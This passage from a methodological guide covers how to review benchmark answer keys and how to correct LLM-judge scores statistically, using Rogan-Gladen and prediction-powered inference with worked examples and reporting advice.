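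The simplest remedy is to have reviewers judge first and see the model's answer afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this to avoid influencing its annotators, who were labelling what texts in several languages revealed about the speaker. The model still helped find oversights. For example, it flagged that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" pointed to a vegetarian speaker, which the annotators had missed. An expert then reviewed a set of items chosen for disagreement. But reviewers may still defer to the model when they see its answer later, as some of the annotators checking the Universal Verifier may have done, so the designer should keep both the first and the final verdict.

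In blind solving, the reviewer answers the question without seeing the answer key, then compares the two. A reviewer who has looked up the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and written "Fosse" will notice a key that reads "Murakami". Blind solving also exposes ambiguous questions, because the reviewer may reach a different but equally defensible answer.

The KLEAR study suggests that the rationale should stay hidden too. GPT-5.4 wrote solutions to exam questions after seeing the official answers. In a sample of 150 questions, it chose the official answer 118 times when it saw only the question and options, and all 150 times when it also saw the solutions with any direct statement of the answer removed. Kim and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the individual steps were correct. A fluent solution written to justify a wrong answer might also lead a human reviewer to choose that answer,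 although the experiment tested only a model.

Blind solving takes longer than approving a key, and it helps only if the reviewer can find the answer. None of these studies measures how many more false keys blind solving would catch. A designer could measure this by randomly assigning reviewers to see or not see the key on items whose true answers are known.

### Expertise, cost, disagreement and fatigue

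Only reviewers with the right background can spot some faults. In one question from a Thai exam, test-takers had to count the nouns in a passage. The correct answer was seven, but the scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking numeral for three, so none of the options was right. Truong and colleagues had recruited a Thai-speaking reviewer, who caught the error. They also recruited two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions and a specialist in mathematics assessment for the school mathematics.

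KLEAR's questions cover medicine, law and finance, and Kim and colleagues labeled 135 of the 287 as requiring specialized knowledge. The reviewers were qualified to judge the Korean, but the researchers do not report any reviewer expertise in these fields.

Expert checking is expensive because it is slow. In the HalluHard study, two postgraduate students took about ten hours to check just over 120 claims. At that pace, checking the running example's 780 keys would take about 65 hours. In KLEAR, human review decreased as the budget ran out. In the first batch, at least two people judged each question. In the second, only one did, and 41 groups of candidates that had passed the automated checks received no human review.

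The single reviewers rejected a similar share of questions at the first attempt (17%) to the larger panels (16%). But after revision, they approved all 12 of the questions they had rejected, while the panels approved only 23 of their 37. This is consistent with a single reviewer being easier to satisfy, but the numbers are small and the two batches contained different questions.

Adding reviewers helps only if the designer has a sensible way to handle disagreement. In a separate part of the KLEAR study, two people with graduate training in language technology rated how much application of knowledge each of 60 questions required, on a four-level scale, and chose the same level for only 57% of them. Requiring unanimous approval, as KLEAR does, catches more faults but also discards more good questions. For a factual answer key, asking reviewers for their sources should work better than counting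 votes, since one may have found a document the others missed.

Fatigue is the limit with the least direct evidence. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* overlooked some labels across more than 10,000 items, but the study does not show whether they made more mistakes over time. Beck and colleagues gave each participant only ten items, too few to cause fatigue. A designer can measure fatigue by mixing in known false keys at regular intervals and comparing the share that reviewers catch early in a session with the share they catch late. Randomizing the question order for each reviewer would also keep the same items from always coming last.

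Some questions will be too hard for any available reviewer to settle. The experts who re-examined Humanity's Last Exam left more than a quarter of its items unsettled. A review form should include "cannot tell", because offering only "right" and "wrong" forces reviewers to guess when they don't know, much as accuracy scoring does to models. If reviewers correctly confirm 680 of the 780 keys and cannot settle the other 100, the error rate for the whole set could be anywhere from zero to 13%. The designer can report that range, or publish only the 680 and accept that the hardest questions are probably among those left out.

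## Correcting a score for the verifier's mistakes

When a model judge grades every response to a test, people can also grade a few hundred of them. Comparing the two sets of grades shows how often the judge is wrong, and a designer can use that error rate to correct the overall score without having people grade everything.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly will score 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 15% = 63%. A model that answers 80% correctly will score 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 15% = 79%. The weaker model's score rises because the wrong answers the judge accepts outnumber the right answers it rejects. The reverse is true for the stronger model, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

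Let θ be a model's true accuracy, F the judge's false acceptance rate and R its false rejection rate. The raw score is

p = θ(1 − R) + (1 − θ)F.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw score is too high if the model's accuracy, θ, is below F/(F + R) and too low if θ is above it. For this judge, the dividing line is 0.15/0.20, or 75%.

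### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rearranging the formula for p gives the true accuracy:

θ = (p − F) / (1 − R − F).

Correcting the two raw scores gives the true values, (63 − 15)/80 = 60% and (79 − 15)/80 = 80%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), because the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease.

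The denominator, 1 − R − F, is called Youden's J. It is the judge's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones, which here is 95% − 15% = 0.80. A perfect judge has a J of 1. If J is 0, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its scores contain no information about accuracy and the formula fails because it would divide by zero. When J is small but not zero, dividing by it magnifies any error in the measured rates.

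The formula can also give impossible results. For example, it would correct a raw score of 97% from this judge to 102.5%. Such a result may be due to chance, or the judge's error rates may have changed since they were measured.

### When the judge's error rates differ between models

Suppose the second model's wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge accepts 30% of them. Its raw score rises to 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 30% = 82%. A designer who measured the judge's error rates on the first model's responses would calculate (82 − 15)/80, or about 84%, which is further from the true 80% than the raw score is. Using error rates measured on the second model's own responses gives (82 − 30)/65 = 80%.

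A correction that uses the same error rates for every model also can't fix a wrong ranking. The formula subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same J, so the order stays the same and the gaps grow. For example, a model that is 78% accurate gets a raw score of 80.7% when the verifier passes 30% of its wrong answers, while a model that is 80% accurate gets 79% when the verifier passes 15% of its wrong answers. The shared correction widens the less accurate model's lead from 1.7 points to 2.1.

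*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports large differences of this kind on MMLU-Pro. Two judges graded answers from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma's answers | J for Qwen's answers | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.25 to 0.02 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.14 to 0.08 |
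| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.46 to −0.13 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.51 to −0.19 |

Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's, and a shared correction gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler also simulated a judge scoring two models with a true gap of 5 points. When the judge's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores.

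A designer therefore needs to measure the error rates separately for each tested model, which takes many human labels. If a model is 80% accurate, the UK AI Security Institute's usual check of 50 responses would include only about 10 wrong answers, far too few to estimate the false acceptance rate. Even 200 responses would include only about 40. If the judge accepted 6 of those 40, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%.

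### Prediction-powered inference

A second method does not require separate estimates of the two error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and a few trustworthy measurements. Applied to a judge, the estimate is

average judge score on the unlabelled responses − average of (judge score − human score) on the labelled responses.

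Suppose the judge accepts 82% of 1,000 responses from the second model. On another 200 responses, people accept 160 and the judge accepts 164. The judge's acceptance rate on those 200 is 2 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 82% − 2% = 80%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's average error affects both terms equally and cancels out. For example, a judge that accepts every response would score the model at 100%. Its score on the labelled responses would be 20 points too high, so the estimate would again be 80%. This judge has a J of 0, so the Rogan-Gladen correction would not work on its scores.

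A poor judge does make the estimate less precise. With a judge that flips a coin, the 95% margin of error would be about ±9.4 points, compared with ±5.5 for the 200 human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adding a weight, λ, to the judge's scores:

average human score + λ × (average judge score on unlabelled responses − average judge score on labelled responses).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, while λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The method uses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

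The next table compares the methods using the 80% accurate model and the original judge, which accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. The judge grades 1,000 responses, and both people and the judge grade another 200 chosen at random. The margins come from the standard large-sample formulas.

| Method | Expected result | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 79% | ±2.5 points |
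| Human labels only | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 80% | ±5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% | ±4.4 points |
| The same, with the best λ | 80% | ±3.9 points |

The raw score has the smallest margin of error, but that margin accounts only for the random choice of test questions, not for the judge's mistakes. With 10,000 responses, the margin would shrink to ±0.8 points, and the interval would usually miss the true value of 80%.

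The Rogan-Gladen correction is barely more precise here than ignoring the judge. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare it mathematically with prediction-powered inference and set out conditions under which prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. Prediction-powered inference also performed better in their simulations.

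### What the labelled sample must be like

Prediction-powered inference requires labelled responses that represent the unlabelled ones, which a random sample provides. Suppose the designer labels only responses from the 60% accurate model, where the original judge is 3 points too generous, and subtracts those 3 points from the judge's score for the 80% accurate model. The corrected score is 79% − 3% = 76%, although the judge was 1 point too harsh on the second model.

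The Rogan-Gladen correction would give the right answer here because the judge's two error rates are the same for both models. Lee and colleagues prefer it because labelled sets are often older than the responses being graded and contain a different share of right answers, which biases prediction-powered inference. But their argument depends on the error rates staying the same, and Fiedler's results show that they may not. With a fresh random sample of each model's responses, both methods work, and prediction-powered inference is usually more precise.

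The labels used to measure the judge's errors must also be separate from any used to develop the judge. If a designer improves the judge's prompt using the same 200 labels, the judge will probably look more accurate on those responses than it is on the rest.

### Results in model evaluation

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested prediction-powered inference on data for which they already had all the human labels or measurements. They hid most of these, estimated each model's performance from the rest, and compared the estimates with the results from the full data. They report the gain as effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge.

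For image-recognition models, the effective sample size rose by about 50%, so 200 labels were as informative as about 300. The gain was similar for models that predict how mutations affect a protein, but only with the adjustable weight. For these models, the original version did worse than the measurements alone.

The gain was smaller for language models. Boyeau and colleagues used 16,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' responses. The effective sample size rose by 20–25% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and by 20–35% across all the judges they tried.

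Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan-Gladen correction on an earlier set of Chatbot Arena comparisons. The correction reduced the average error in the estimated win rates of all six models. But none of the seven judges was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than the human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot responses, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. By their formula, the minimum accuracy for a judge that is equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers is 85% when the model being scored is 50% accurate, and 89% when that model is 80% accurate.

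Later methods are designed to avoid losing precision when a judge is poor. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes one that adjusts how much it relies on the judge as evidence of the judge's accuracy accumulates, and reverts to human data alone if the judge is too inaccurate.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no better at its task than the tested model, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Even with unlimited judge scores, an estimate from 200 human labels can then be no more precise than one from 400 human labels and no judge.

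The proof starts from the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The best possible correction multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is correct at least 50% of the time but no more often than the tested model is. In that case, the multiplier is at most 2.

With the original judge, the benefit falls as the model improves. On the 80% accurate model, the judge's verdicts are correct 93% of the time. The judge is right more often than the model, so the limit of 2 does not apply. Here ρ² is 0.62, so 200 labels can be worth up to about 520. On a 95% accurate model, the same judge is correct 94.5% of the time, slightly less often than the model. ρ² falls to 0.37, and 200 labels are worth at most about 320.

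The theorem assumes that every response is either right or wrong, that the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, and that people label a random sample. It also assumes that the correction doesn't use the content of the questions, for example to predict where the judge will fail. If the judge reports a probability instead, a similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference, but not necessarily for every other method.

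The assumption about the judge's ability matters most. It is reasonable when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, as when the judge has no source for checking the answer to a factual question. It may fail when the judge has a trusted reference answer or when checking is much easier than solving. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the maximum multiplier rises from 2 to 4.

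Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' responses. With yes-or-no verdicts, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and on MMLU it was often far below 2. These models are old, but the theorem also applies to new ones. The gains Boyeau and colleagues measured are also well within the limit.

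### Reporting a judge-based score

Lee and colleagues recommend publishing a corrected score with a confidence interval that accounts for chance in both which responses the judge graded and which ones people labelled. Fiedler adds that anyone comparing models should report J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals for both. A shared correction is unsafe if the interval for the difference excludes zero, and it may still be unsafe if the interval includes zero, because a small sample could miss a real difference.

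For the 80% accurate model and the original judge, such a report could read:

> The judge graded 1,000 responses, giving a raw score of 79%. The corrected score is 80%, with a 95% interval of 76% to 84%. The correction uses another 200 responses, chosen at random and labelled by people. The judge accepted 152 of the 160 they labelled right and 6 of the 40 they labelled wrong.

The counts let readers recalculate the correction and see that the false acceptance rate rests on only 40 responses. Readers could do neither if the report said only that the judge agreed with people on 93% of responses. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement could score one model 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, so its raw scores would reliably rank only models more than 20 points apart.

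*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, is a good example of careful reporting. The study used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates in a Rogan-Gladen correction and stated the assumption that they were constant across all the pairs.

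They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on randomly redrawn data to see how much the result varies. In each of 10,000 rounds, they varied the classifier's error rates and redrew whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are likely to resemble each other. Treating all 65,704 pairs as independent would probably have made the interval too narrow. Treating several test questions about one document as independent would probably have the same effect. When two models answer the same questions, Fiedler similarly redraws each question together with both models' responses.

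The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding test questions reduces error from the choice of questions but not error from disagreement between judges. A designer could grade the same responses with several judges and report how much the score changes.

When a judge finds no failures, the correction cannot produce a useful estimate of the true failure rate, and without human data nobody can put an upper limit on that rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge of AI agents that handle customer transactions. The judge recognized only about a fifth of the known types of failure, and in one batch it reported a failure rate of 0%. If people have measured the share s of failures that a judge catches, and the n responses are a random sample, the upper limit is about 3/(n × s), as in the discussion of human reviewers. With 300 responses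 and s = 0.2, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%.

Some designers instead try to remove one suspected bias, such as a preference for long responses. This can make results worse if people share the preference for good reason. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length helped on a dataset where length was irrelevant to quality, but hurt on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries where longer summaries also received higher human scores. Designers can use human labels to find out which case applies before correcting.

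### What no correction can repair

Every method described here assumes that the human labels are correct. Suppose reviewers accept a tenth of the wrong answers from the model that is 80% accurate. On average, they will mark 82% of its answers correct, and the corrected score will also average 82%. Adding more labels of the same quality would narrow the interval around 82% and make the result look more certain. If reviewers grade against a false answer key, the corrected score will measure agreement with that key.

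If reviewers see the judge's verdict first and defer to it, the judge will appear more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small.

A correction also changes only the total. In the running example, a verifier that accepts 95% of true keys and 10% of false ones accepted 780 of the 1,000 keys. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives (78 − 10)/(95 − 10) = 80% as the share of keys that were true. The designer can therefore estimate that 200 keys were false and that the verifier accepted 20 of them, but someone still has to check the questions to find out which 20.
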